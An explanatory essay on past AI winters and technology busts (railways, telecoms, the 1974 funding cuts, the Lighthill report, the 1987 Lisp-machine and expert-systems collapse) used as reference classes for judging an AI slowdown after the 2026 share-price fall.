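# AI winters and general-purpose technology busts as precedents for an AI slowdown in the late 2020s

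## Reference classes, and what would count as a winter

An AI winter is a period of years in which funders cut spending on artificial intelligence and research slows. The phrase first appeared in 1984, as the topic of a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The panelists had nuclear winter in mind and described a chain reaction in which pessimism among AI researchers would spread to the press, funders would make deep cuts, and serious research would end. By the usual count, there have been two winters, which began in 1974 and 1987.

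The collapses in railways, electric power and the internet ended differently. Investors lost heavily and many of the companies that had built the networks failed, but the technology kept spreading. Such a collapse is a bust, a large fall in an industry's share prices and in investment in it after a boom.

AI shares fell hard in the autumn of 2026, and commentators have cited both sets of precedents. In a report that year, the Deutsche Bank strategist Adrian Cox drew fourteen lessons from AI's seventy years of booms and busts, according to 张, in *人工智能70年* ("Seventy Years of Artificial Intelligence"). Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, preferred the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, after which demand eventually caught up with the new networks, though many of the companies that built them had failed by then. The choice of precedent determines much of the forecast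 before anyone has looked closely at AI itself. A repeat of the 1987 AI winter would mean years of thin budgets and slow research, while a repeat of the telecoms bust would mean bankruptcies, cheap capacity and more people using AI in 2032 than in 2026.

### Forecasting from past cases

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a present case to use in forecasting it. The base rate is how often a given outcome occurred in that class.

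The psychologist Daniel Kahneman came upon the method by accident. In 1976 he was leading a team in Israel writing a high school course on judgment and decision making. After about a year he had everyone write down how long the rest would take, and the answers ran from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox replied that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The book took eight more years, and no school ever used it. Kahneman and the business scholar Dan Lovallo told the story in a 1993 paper, in a passage that *Kahneman's planning anecdote* reproduces. They called the team's estimates the inside view, because they came from the details of the project, and called Fox's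 figures the outside view.

Fox had known those figures all along, yet his own written estimate was as optimistic as everyone else's. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman called the accuracy of the outside view in his own case a fluke, since one success proves little. He recommended starting from the base rate, then adjusting it for whatever is known about the particular case.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the idea into a three-step procedure. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. For British roads, he had 172 completed projects to draw on. Based on their outcomes, a planner who would accept a 50% risk of going over budget should add 15% to the estimated cost, and one who would accept only a 20% risk should add 32%. The UK Department for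 Transport adopted the method in 2004.

Flyvbjerg said a reference class must be broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a true comparison. He conceded that the right class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes with no precedent. These limits matter a good deal for AI, because there have been far fewer than 172 AI booms to compare.

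### The same case in several classes

Even with good data, the forecast depends on which reference class the planner chooses. Flyvbjerg grouped guided buses on wheels with roads and guided buses on tracks with rail, though the two are rather similar. To limit the chance of an overrun to 50%, a planner adds 15% to the estimate for a road project and 40% for a rail project. A guided bus scheme estimated at £100 million therefore needs a budget of £115 million if the planner classes it with roads, or £140 million if the planner classes it with rail.

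Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many classes, and those classes have different base rates. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that no theory of probability escapes the problem, because a probability always depends on how the case is described and can change with the description. A later paper, *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, describes how statistical tools can reduce the problem across a large batch of predictions. Those tools cannot solve it for an individual case such as the AI boom.

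By the usual account, both previous AI booms ended in winter. If the current boom is instead classed as the building of a great network, it has three precedents in railways, electricity and the internet, and in none of them did the bust stop the technology. These samples are tiny, but the larger problem is that people compiled both lists knowing the outcomes. The list of AI winters includes only booms that went bad, and omits the enthusiasm for machine learning that began around 2012 and grew into the present boom. The list of networks includes only technologies now known to have succeeded. A real base rate requires a single class that includes both successes and failures.

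### Choosing by mechanism

A better way to pick a precedent is to look for a shared mechanism, the chain of causes that led from the boom to its outcome. Surface resemblance is easier to find but much less useful. In *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, Mackintosh (2026) compared the share price falls of 2000 and 2026, measured from each peak to the end of 2000 or to late November 2026. Intel fell 60% in the first period and 64% in the second, Nvidia 62% and 48%, and Cisco 52% and 30%. He observed that from these figures alone, it would be hard to call one episode a burst bubble and the other not. That is fair, but his list covers only companies that still exist, so it omits the dot-com firms that went to zero, and shares can fall by the same amount for quite different reasons. Mackintosh himself noted one large difference, that the dot-com bust led to a recession and the AI sell-off so far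 had not. The comparison also doesn't show whether customers stopped buying or engineers stopped improving the product.

The word "AI" can mislead in the same way. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, examined the common argument that today's AI forecasts are probably too optimistic because people have repeatedly overhyped AI before. He found that the hype of 1956 to 1973 included hopes of machines with human-level intelligence, while the second wave, in the early 1980s, was more about expert systems, which are programs for narrow commercial jobs. Only the first wave, then, helps us judge whether forecasts of human-level AI run too high.

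Choosing precedents by mechanism does not always favor the optimistic ones. In the early 1970s a few government agencies paid for much of AI research, so a few officials could end that funding. In 2026 four companies account for a very large share of data center spending, so funding is again concentrated, despite the difference in scale. Railway track lasted for decades after its owners failed, whereas the chips in a data center age within years. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, call the analogy with earlier technology booms "useful but dangerous". They argue that AI differs from railways and dot-com firms in its supply chain, how it makes money and how institutions have adopted it.

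But a forecaster who chooses which features define the reference class can choose them to get the answer they want, which reintroduces the inside view. Flyvbjerg's rule for cost estimates partly guards against this by letting planners depart from the class figure only if they have evidence that they are better or worse at estimating than their predecessors were.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

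Railways, electricity and the internet each went through a crash, and all three have been classed as general-purpose technologies. The usual definition, which the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave in 1995, is a technology that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts inventions in the industries that use it. They called the third property innovational complementarity. For example, better electric motors made it worth redesigning factories, which in turn made it worth building better motors. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, the factory system, electricity, semiconductors and the internet among its examples. It does not list railways, which some economists count separately from steam.

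A general-purpose technology has many groups of users, each with its own reasons to keep using it even if a supplier fails. Investors can still lose money on a technology that works, partly because users have to reorganize around it before they get the full benefit, and the builders' debts may fall due first. A speech published in April 2026 by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, put this delay at several decades for electric power and more than twenty years for computers, counting from the first personal computers to the productivity boom of the late 1990s. The speaker thought the delay could be considerably shorter for AI, which more than 1.2 billion people had used in under three years.

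Putting AI in this class is partly a forecast. AI is plainly in wide use and improving, but it is less clear how much it will change the industries that adopt it. Economists have usually applied the label in hindsight.

### Winter, plateau or continued progress

Historians use "winter" too loosely for forecasting. Muehlhauser found that some histories date the first winter from about 1973, while the computer scientist Nils Nilsson described the decade from 1975 as "boomtimes". A usable definition needs a funding threshold and a separate condition for research.

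In an AI winter, yearly funding for AI falls by at least half and stays down for years, and frontier research, meaning work on the most capable systems, slows sharply. Both conditions have to hold. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend up to $720 billion in 2026, mainly on AI data centers. As a rough guide, their spending would have to fall to $360 billion or less and stay there for years to meet the first condition. The second is needed because if spending doubles every year or two, halving it only returns it to its level a year or two earlier, when research was already moving quickly.

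A plateau is milder than a winter: spending levels off or falls, AI use keeps growing, and frontier progress is clearly slower than it was from 2023 to 2026. Continued progress means that frontier capabilities improve about as fast as in those years, or faster, even if AI shares lose four fifths of their value.

Spending could also keep growing while progress slows, which fits none of the three. This would probably not last. Once the companies funding AI noticed the slowdown, they would have reason to spend less, and the result would be a plateau or worse.

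### Share prices, investment and technical progress

A fall in AI share prices, a fall in investment and an end to progress can each happen without the others. Commentators often treat a fall in share prices as a fall in investment, and a fall in investment as the end of progress.

An asset's price can fall even when the business behind it hasn't changed. Wang and Chen write the price as P = F + B, where F is the fundamental value (what the asset's future cash flows are worth today) and B is a bubble component, which survives only while buyers expect to sell to someone else for more. B can vanish and leave the business as it was. F can also fall for reasons outside the business, because investors divide a profit due in t years by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly return they require. If r rises from 8% to 10%, a profit due in ten years loses about 17% of its present value, even if the technology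 and its customers stay the same. This mattered in November 2026, when, as Croucher noted, ten-year US Treasury yields stood near 5% and the Federal Reserve was still raising rates.

Investment can stay high while share prices fall, at least for a while. Veiga (2026), in *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits*, described a day in June when Amazon and Alphabet shares fell about 5%, in the same year as the $720 billion plan. In November the Nasdaq lost 10% in a week, its worst since 2020, although the chipmaker Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies order chips and buildings well in advance, so a few weeks of falling prices would not affect spending yet even if they were going to.

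Technical progress can stall before funding falls, or continue afterwards. The US government began funding machine translation in 1954 and continued for about a decade despite disappointing results, stopping only after a critical report in 1966. After 2000, engineers kept improving the internet while telecoms companies slashed their investment.

The three are still linked. A company can ignore its share price for years if it builds out of its own profits, but not if it sells shares or borrows to build. Croucher worried most that a fall in valuations might turn into a credit problem, which would do much more damage. Lower investment in turn means less computing power for research, though better methods may make up some of the loss.

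### Seven questions for every case

Asking the same questions of every boom, AI's included, leaves a forecaster less room to pick the convenient features.

1. Who paid for the research? One agency can end a program with one decision. Thousands of customers will not all stop on the same day.
2. How much did users pay? Their money keeps coming after investors have left. A field without paying users depends on the patience of its backers.
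3. Was the boom funded by cash, shares or debt? Shareholders can lose everything while the trains still run. Lenders can force a company into bankruptcy, and their own losses may spread to firms that had nothing to do with the boom.
4. What ended it? Disappointing results count against the technology. Higher interest rates, overbuilding or a cheaper rival product may not.
5. Did use fall? Physical quantities such as passengers carried or electricity sold are the best measure, because revenue can drop merely because prices did.
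6. Did technical progress stop? Use can go on growing for years on the strength of methods already known, so a healthy answer to the fifth question does not settle this one. The difference between a plateau and continued progress rests on it.
7. How long did recovery take? The answer needs a subject. Shareholders, builders and researchers can recover many years apart, and some of them never do.

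## The 1974 downturn in government research funding

Between 1966 and 1974, several of the government agencies that paid for most AI research in the United States and Britain lost patience with it and cut their funding. By the usual account, these cuts caused the first AI winter, which lasted until about 1980. The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that the cuts amounted to a winter, and argued in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023) that the field kept growing throughout the 1970s.

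### ALPAC and machine translation

Machine translation lost its funding first. The US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had funded it mainly to read Russian documents. In 1963 they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

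ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gave two possible grounds for funding work on machine translation. It might be challenging research relevant to the agency's mission, or it might promise clear savings or a better service. The committee judged machine translation on the second ground alone, and found that the government already had more translators than it needed. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators registered for work and no requests for a full-time translator.

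Machine translation wasn't fast or cheap either. According to the committee's figures, which Hutchins (1996) reviewed in *ALPAC*, documents took 109 days to pass through the Air Force's translation system, mainly because of editing and production, while outside contractors took at least 65. The committee also counted readers' time, assuming that people needed twice as long to read raw machine output as a good human translation. Each extra reader therefore made the machine version more expensive, and above 20 readers the human translation cost less overall.

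In the chapter *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, the committee put government spending on machine translation and related subjects at some $20 million over ten years. Historians have repeated that figure, but Hutchins thinks it is too high because it includes research in Britain, a linguistics project that few people at the time connected with translation, and military grants spent largely on computer equipment. He estimates that the US spent closer to $12–13 million on machine translation research itself.

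Pierce wanted research on language to continue. He proposed spending $2.5–3 million a year on basic computational linguistics at four or five centers. This was more than the failed machine translation program had received, which would have been only $2 million a year even if the full $20 million had gone to it. He thought small experiments had misled researchers and that they needed larger grammars and dictionaries to make progress.

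Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial US funding of machine translation for about twenty years, but he also shows that much of the decline came before it. Projects at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's ended in 1964, while Georgetown University received no funding after 1963. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. Nelson (1967), writing in Science a few months after the report, still listed Georgetown among the few institutions with a project, so some work there may have outlasted its grant. ALPAC probably completed a withdrawal that sponsors had already begun.

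### Congress and the Mansfield Amendment

The rest of American AI depended mainly on the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, according to Haigh, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. By the 1970s, Carnegie Mellon University was also a major recipient. The agency supported well-connected groups without formal competitive review and did not require them to deliver anything specific. J. C. R. Licklider, who founded its computing office, described this approach as funding people rather than projects.

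Congress ended that approach with the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which required the agency to support research tied to a military mission instead of open-ended basic research. Haigh dates this ban to 1973 and links it to worries, during the Vietnam War, that the military had too much power over university research. The rule covered defense research in general and was not a judgment on AI, which suffered because it relied so heavily on one defense agency.

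The effect on AI depended on how officials applied the rule. Researchers now had to show that their work would soon have military uses, and DARPA moved money toward defined goals such as autonomous tanks and battle management systems. The roboticist Hans Moravec later said that some DARPA staff also wanted to punish researchers for promising too much, by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. This is one researcher's recollection, and it doesn't establish how many contracts shrank or by how much in total.

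### The Lighthill report

The Science Research Council was the main funder of AI research in Britain, and the main research groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex. Edinburgh wanted the council to buy it a PDP-10, the American computer that most US researchers used. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) describes how staff in Edinburgh's AI department also quarreled over administrative work and access to computers after the department's chair, Richard Gregory, left in 1970.

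The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked for an independent view from Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician at Cambridge who had never worked on AI. Lighthill spent about two months reading and corresponding, and charged for 39 days, at a total cost of £491.40. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) used the archives to show that the council steered the supposedly independent report from an early stage. Haigh goes further and says that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh.

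Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972, and the council published it in 1973 with comments from four other scientists. Historians call the collection (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) the *Lighthill Report*.

Lighthill sorted AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or assemble products. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was a "bridge" between them, which he identified with building robots, though he also put chess programs in it. He saw respectable but disappointing progress in categories A and C. He saw very little progress in category B, and without it to connect the other two, he doubted that AI was a single field.

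His main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion. A program that has n options at each step and must plan r steps ahead faces n^r possible sequences. With ten options per step, there are 100,000 sequences over five steps and 10 billion over ten, and a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. Lighthill therefore thought that better hardware would not rescue general problem-solving programs.

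Programmers could shorten the search with heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look first. But Lighthill pointed out that these rules came from human experts. After about 25 years of work, the best chess programs played at roughly the level of an English county club player, and they relied on people to decide what made a position strong. DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data, succeeded because its designers had built a great deal of chemical knowledge into it. Lighthill concluded that programs did well in narrow subjects that their authors knew thoroughly, while a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

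Lighthill's account of combinatorial explosion describes the programs of 1972 well. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) treats the explosion as one of several real mathematical barriers to the methods of the time, but adds that such barriers did not cause the winters by themselves. Lighthill's forecast was less sound. He expected AI to split up over the next 25 years, with automation and brain research joining neighboring fields while the bridge category lost first prestige and then money. He gave no costed recommendations, but he was writing for the body that controlled much of that money.

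### The replies published with it

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, made the fullest case against Lighthill. He said that category B should stand for basic research, which aimed to find the general principles of intelligent behavior. He wrote that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and that one of their goals was to learn how to use heuristics against it. He also credited basic research with programming languages that people in the other two categories used.

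Yet Sutherland thought much British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and that Britain had too few first-class researchers to make good use of a sum such as £1 million straight away. He proposed generous support for a few able individuals over five to seven years, and access to a PDP-10.

Michie objected that Lighthill had read the leading Americans but had not asked for their opinions. John McCarthy, who led the AI laboratory at Stanford, complained in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill referred to many authors but to no specific papers. Michie also thought AI researchers should use robots to test theories of intelligence, as engineers use wind tunnels to test theories of flight.

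The other two commentators mostly took Lighthill's side, so the council received no united defense of AI, even from Edinburgh. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, thought "artificial intelligence" was too vague a label to have a policy about. He warned that ending support for AI would be as disastrous as giving it privileged access to money. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked with Michie at Edinburgh, valued AI mainly for what it could reveal about human thought, and coined the term "cognitive science" in his reply. He had some sympathy for Sutherland's defense of basic research.

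Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, according to Bushell. Work continued at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex, but the next major effort came only with a 1982 review meeting and the £350 million Alvey computing program that followed, which included AI. Lighthill, who was not a neutral judge, claimed however in a 1982 letter that Agar quotes that the reorganization after his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh, with Michie sidelined.

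British AI research was too small for any damage to it to account for a worldwide winter. Michie estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times as large. If so, closing every British laboratory would have removed at most about 5% of the two countries' combined work. The report could still have influenced funders abroad, but Haigh considers it unclear whether it did.

### DARPA's speech contract

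In 1971 DARPA began a five-year program on speech understanding, hoping for a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands. Carnegie Mellon produced one that recognized English only when the speaker used words in a particular order. By the usual account, DARPA felt cheated and canceled a contract worth $3 million a year in 1974. That was more than the whole American machine translation program received in an average year.

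The date is doubtful, however. When the program ended in 1976, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems, Hearsay-II and Harpy, and two other teams demonstrated theirs. Work at the university had clearly not stopped in 1974, so DARPA may have cut only part of the money, or cut it later than usually reported. Harpy came closest to the program's original goals because its designers had built in information about what a speaker might say. This reliance on built-in information fitted Lighthill's point about narrow knowledge and made the method hard to transfer to other tasks. Even so, commercial speech recognition later drew on techniques from the Carnegie Mellon team.

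### A field with almost no customers

AI laboratories had almost no income to replace these grants. Haigh suggests that the field was so exposed to cuts perhaps mainly because it failed, for its first few decades, to produce technology with clear commercial potential. Its researchers therefore had to keep persuading a few wealthy sponsors that a spectacular success was near.

The exceptions were small. Michie helped launch a university company that sold compilers and other software for POP-2, a programming language from his department. Computer manufacturers funded chess programs, partly as advertising. But where industry wanted automation, conventional engineering usually provided it before AI could. Lighthill's examples were an automatic landing system for aircraft that performed better than human pilots and a British firm that sold machines for analyzing microscope images, neither of which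 used AI methods. AI had no products with large sales until the expert systems of the 1980s.

The laboratories were funded by grants and had no shareholders or lenders, so the cuts could end a project or send a researcher to another university, but they could not set off a chain of bankruptcies.

### Was it a winter?

Haigh tested the standard account against the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report appeared in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what were supposedly the worst years of the winter, it had grown by about 23% a year to 3,500 members. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART.

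Haigh's evidence on publications is weaker. In Google's database of scanned books, the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common from 1970 to 1980. Its growth had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which most histories describe as a golden age. This measures how often authors, including critics of the field, used the term, and does not count research papers. Haigh suspects that counts of papers, students and researchers would also show steady growth, but he has not compiled them.

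He gives no yearly totals for US funding. He argues that DARPA's cuts fell hardest on a few famous laboratories, whose members later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs, so their bad years came to be told as the history of the whole field. Meanwhile, responsibility for basic research was shifting to the National Science Foundation. This is plausible, but it leaves open how much of the lost money the foundation replaced. Membership figures cannot show this, because joining an interest group costs far less than running a laboratory.

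Haigh makes a strong case that people did not desert AI. His case is weaker on frontier research, because DARPA squeezed the laboratories that were doing most of it. Those laboratories do seem to have kept their lead. MIT, Stanford, the nearby research institute SRI and Carnegie Mellon still dominated the 1977 international AI conference, which drew nearly 1,000 registrants. Researchers in the 1970s also turned from pure reasoning toward ways of representing knowledge. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex in 1974 and went on to develop methods for computer vision there. The Japanese government had announced a £40 million program to automate factory assembly shortly before Lighthill wrote.

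American machine translation probably met both the funding and research conditions for a winter, and British basic research met at least the funding condition. Nobody has shown that AI as a whole met either. The standard account is right only in the narrower claim that a few officials could deprive a specialty or a national program of funding within a few years, because nobody else was paying for it. Haigh dates the real winter to the end of the 1980s, and in a follow-up column in Communications of the ACM he describes it as a two-decade slump.

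Neural networks, the ancestors of today's AI systems, had an especially bad decade, though this would not be visible in membership totals. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of networks with a single layer. Such a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, multiplies them by weights and outputs "yes" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. No choice of weights makes it output "yes" only when exactly one input is on. b must be zero or negative for the network to output "no" when both inputs are off, and w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive for it to output "yes" to each input alone. Adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Because b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b must also be above zero, so the network outputs "yes" when both inputs are on.

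Networks with more layers do not have this limit, but nobody in the 1960s knew how to train them. Some theoretical work continued, though researchers struggled to fund large neural network projects until interest revived in the mid-1980s.

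## The 1987 collapse of the expert systems market

Expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's judgment in a narrow job, gave AI the paying customers it had lacked in the 1970s. By the mid-1980s large companies were buying both the software and special computers to run it. In 1987 sales of those computers fell steeply, and the leading software firms were losing money and laying off staff. The 1987 collapse is therefore stronger evidence than the 1974 winter against the view that customers protect AI from a winter.

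### XCON and its rules

The best-known expert system configured computers. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold VAX minicomputers to order. A typical order had about 90 components, including cabinets, devices and cables, and these worked together only in certain combinations. DEC first tried to automate the job with a conventional program and failed. It then turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote R1, later known as XCON.

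An expert system keeps its knowledge separate from the program that reasons with it. The knowledge consists largely of if-then rules that programmers draw from human experts. The reasoning program, or inference engine, matches those rules against the facts of a case. XCON used a method called forward chaining. It started with the customer's order, found a rule whose conditions the order met, and carried out that rule's instruction, such as adding a part. It then looked for the next rule that applied, and continued until the specification was complete. In principle, engineers could cover a new product by adding rules, without changing the engine.

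By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. But DEC kept changing its products, and rewriting the rules was expensive. *A History of AI* reports that the system came to need 59 technical staff and still fell behind. Even at $100,000 each, they would have cost DEC about $6 million a year, well below the claimed savings. XCON therefore probably paid for itself, but a company with fewer orders would have paid more per order for the same upkeep.

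Other claims are harder to believe. An industry analyst recalls in Software Memories' *AI memories* that a United Airlines speaker told a 1984 conference an in-house pricing system was earning the airline over $100 million a year. The analyst assumed the speaker had misspoken, but others in the room believed the claim. Meanwhile, Teknowledge, a leading vendor, was showing customers a wine adviser with about 40 rules.

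### Sales and forecasts

The industry was small, and nobody knows its exact size. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) found that reputable magazines printed very different figures for the same year. It puts sales of expert systems at $74 million in 1985. The market for Lisp machines, the special computers named after the programming language they ran, was about $200 million in 1986. Total investment was larger, at around $1 billion in 1985, according to estimates cited in *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026). Sales figures would also leave out the systems that companies such as IBM and General Motors were building for their own use.

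In 1986, forecasters expected the AI market to reach $2 billion to $12 billion by 1990. Phillips puts actual revenue at around $400 million but does not make clear for which year.

Symbolics, a company that came out of MIT's AI laboratory, had 58% of the Lisp machine market in 1986. Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), from the same laboratory, had 13%, Texas Instruments 12% and Xerox 9%. The totals below combine Symbolics's product and service revenue, as given in *Symbolics, Inc* by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues.

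| Symbolics' fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

Product sales fell by 45% in two years, while income from services doubled because existing customers still wanted training and advice. In the quarter that ended in March 1986, Symbolics (1986) reported revenue of $30.8 million, up 71% from a year earlier. Two quarters later it lost $18.1 million, and it soon laid off 160 people, 17% of its staff, as the trade publication Tech Monitor reported. It lost over $25 million in all of fiscal 1987.

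### How ordinary workstations overtook the Lisp machine

AI researchers liked Lisp because it let them change programs quickly and handle data whose form they could not predict. Each piece of data carried a label giving its type, and the computer had to check these labels while the program ran. On ordinary hardware, the checks could make a simple addition take five times as long. Memory was also a problem, since a Lisp program on the laboratories' PDP-10s could reach only 2^18 locations (about 262,000) and shared the machine with other users.

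Tom Knight and Richard Greenblatt at MIT therefore designed a single-user computer for Lisp. It checked the labels during arithmetic instead of beforehand, and its instructions were compact. A short program for computing factorials took 160 bits on Knight's machine and 576 on the PDP-10.

Lisp machine makers struggled to keep their lead in speed because general-purpose chips kept improving. Phillips explains this using Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 18 months. If speed doubles at the same rate and the specialized machine does not improve, a fivefold lead disappears in about three and a half years. To keep the lead, the specialized machine's maker has to improve it just as fast, and fund each new design from far fewer sales. Lisp machine makers had sold perhaps 7,000 machines in total by 1988. Sun and Apollo, which sold general-purpose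 workstations, could spread their development costs over a much wider range of customers.

Changes in software then removed the remaining reason to buy a Lisp machine. By 1984, a small firm called Gold Hill was selling a $495 version of Lisp for personal computers, and other firms produced Lisp for workstations. Later, AI software companies such as Carnegie Group began rewriting their tools in C, which ran on nearly every computer. Tech Monitor called the move a "body blow" to Symbolics. Corporate computer departments welcomed the switch to C because their databases and other programs were not written in Lisp, and Lisp programmers were scarce and expensive.

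The makers responded by cutting prices. A Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, and Texas Instruments, which could afford to lose money on its own model, pushed prices down further. Each cut left the makers less to spend on the next chip. Knight told Phillips that the Symbolics machine was still much better than a Sun workstation for productivity but cost about twice as much. By 1999 a general-purpose DEC processor could emulate the Symbolics hardware in software and run about as fast as the original chips.

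Management decisions at Symbolics made things worse. The company designed its own chips, circuit boards, operating system and email program, and in 1986 it signed ten-year leases on offices it soon did not need. The Star Wars missile defense program, which had paid for many expert systems, put growing sums into DARPA's computing projects until 1992, according to Roland's *Strategic Computing* (2002). It is therefore doubtful that the end of the program explains part of the fall in sales, as Graylin and colleagues suggest, though the program may well have bought fewer Lisp machines.

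LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Texas Instruments' automation and AI business lost money that year, partly because it set aside funds when a major customer, presumably LMI, went bankrupt, according to Tech Monitor's *Texas Instruments 1987 net sales declined moderately*. Xerox moved its AI products into a separate company in 1988 and closed it the next year. Texas Instruments dropped its Lisp machine in 1991. Symbolics cut its workforce by about half and briefly returned to profit, but filed for bankruptcy in January 1993.

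### Why the systems were costly to extend

Faster and cheaper computers did not improve the rules in expert systems. McCarthy called these systems brittle, meaning that a small advance in knowledge or change in practice could make one obsolete. MYCIN, a Stanford program that chose antibiotics about as well as physicians did, had a rule that pointed to a particular bacterium when a badly burned patient had meningitis and two other conditions held. Such a rule is useful only in the cases its author had in mind. The program had no common sense to apply to other cases and could not learn from its mistakes. Senator describes a system's results at or beyond the edge of its knowledge as unreliable at best.

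Adding rules made a system broader but harder to maintain, because a new rule could interfere with the old ones. Teknowledge's wine adviser, with 40 rules, had 780 possible pairs of rules, and a system with 1,000 rules had almost half a million. Most pairs never interacted, but someone had to know which ones did. It was also hard to find people who could supply the knowledge, since many experts struggled to explain how they reached a decision.

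Customers bore most of this cost. Teknowledge, Carnegie Group, IntelliCorp and Inference, which the press nicknamed the Gang of Four, mostly sold shells, inference engines without any rules. Buyers had to write the rules and connect the result to their own databases. Few had the staff to do it, so the vendors ended up doing much of the work as consultants. A consulting business can grow only by hiring, so this work lacked the advantage of a software product, which costs almost nothing to copy. Custom work made up 90% of Carnegie Group's revenue in 1986, and by 1989 the company had never reported a profit.

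Even a system that worked might save little. Senator notes that diagnosis is only a small part of what doctors do, so automating it had little effect on their overall productivity. Phillips concludes that companies put very few of the expert systems they built in the 1980s into use.

### DARPA's cuts

The US government was both a customer of the AI firms and the main sponsor of the research behind them. DARPA began a large program called Strategic Computing in 1983, partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. In 1986, general budget cuts reduced funding for DARPA's computing offices by 31%, but managers largely spared AI. AI funding within Strategic Computing fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, then rose to $22.9 million in 1987.

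Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in the fall of 1987 and targeted AI for cuts. He thought machine intelligence was possible in theory, but that computers were too slow and the existing methods did not scale up. He compared the attempt to rowing to the moon, which extra rowers would not make possible. He preferred to put DARPA's limited money into fields that were already moving quickly. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon showed him three years of measured progress in speech recognition, language and self-driving vehicles, he told them he saw no new ideas.

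According to Roland, the office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, a cut of about a third. Expert systems funding fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990. Schwartz also gave the basic AI research program $21.8 million instead of the planned $30.6 million. But he raised spending on speech recognition and Carnegie Mellon's self-driving van, and started a program in neural modeling. Much of the money he took from AI went to parallel computers, which divide a job among many processors. But Thinking Machines, a leading maker of these computers that DARPA had supported, went bankrupt in 1994.

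The cuts to basic AI research did not last long. Robert Simpson, who managed AI programs at DARPA, compiled a list of more than eighty AI systems in operation or in prototype. His arguments persuaded Craig Fields, who had backed Schwartz's cuts before becoming DARPA's director, to restore much of the basic AI funding for 1991.

Phillips counts falling DARPA spending among the causes of the firms' troubles. The cuts may have deepened those troubles, but the market declined first, and Symbolics was already making heavy losses a year before Schwartz arrived at DARPA.

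### What survived

The Gang of Four companies shrank, and larger firms eventually bought some of them. By 1992 Carnegie Group had been profitable for eight quarters in a row, though it depended on a few large clients, and the British firm Logica bought it for $35 million in 1998. None of the four still exists. Gensym did better for a time. The team behind LMI's software for controlling industrial processes formed it after leaving in 1986, shortly before LMI failed. By 1999 Gensym had over 250 employees and yearly revenue of $35 million.

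The methods lasted longer than most of the companies. Oracle and other database makers built rule processing into their products. Inference's software influenced CLIPS, which NASA developed in the mid-1980s as a tool for writing rule-based programs. Trilogy's founders drew on XCON for software that helped companies configure and sell their products, and a related firm applied the idea to selling personal computers online. Lisp machines also offered windows, a mouse and linked online documentation years before most office workers had them.

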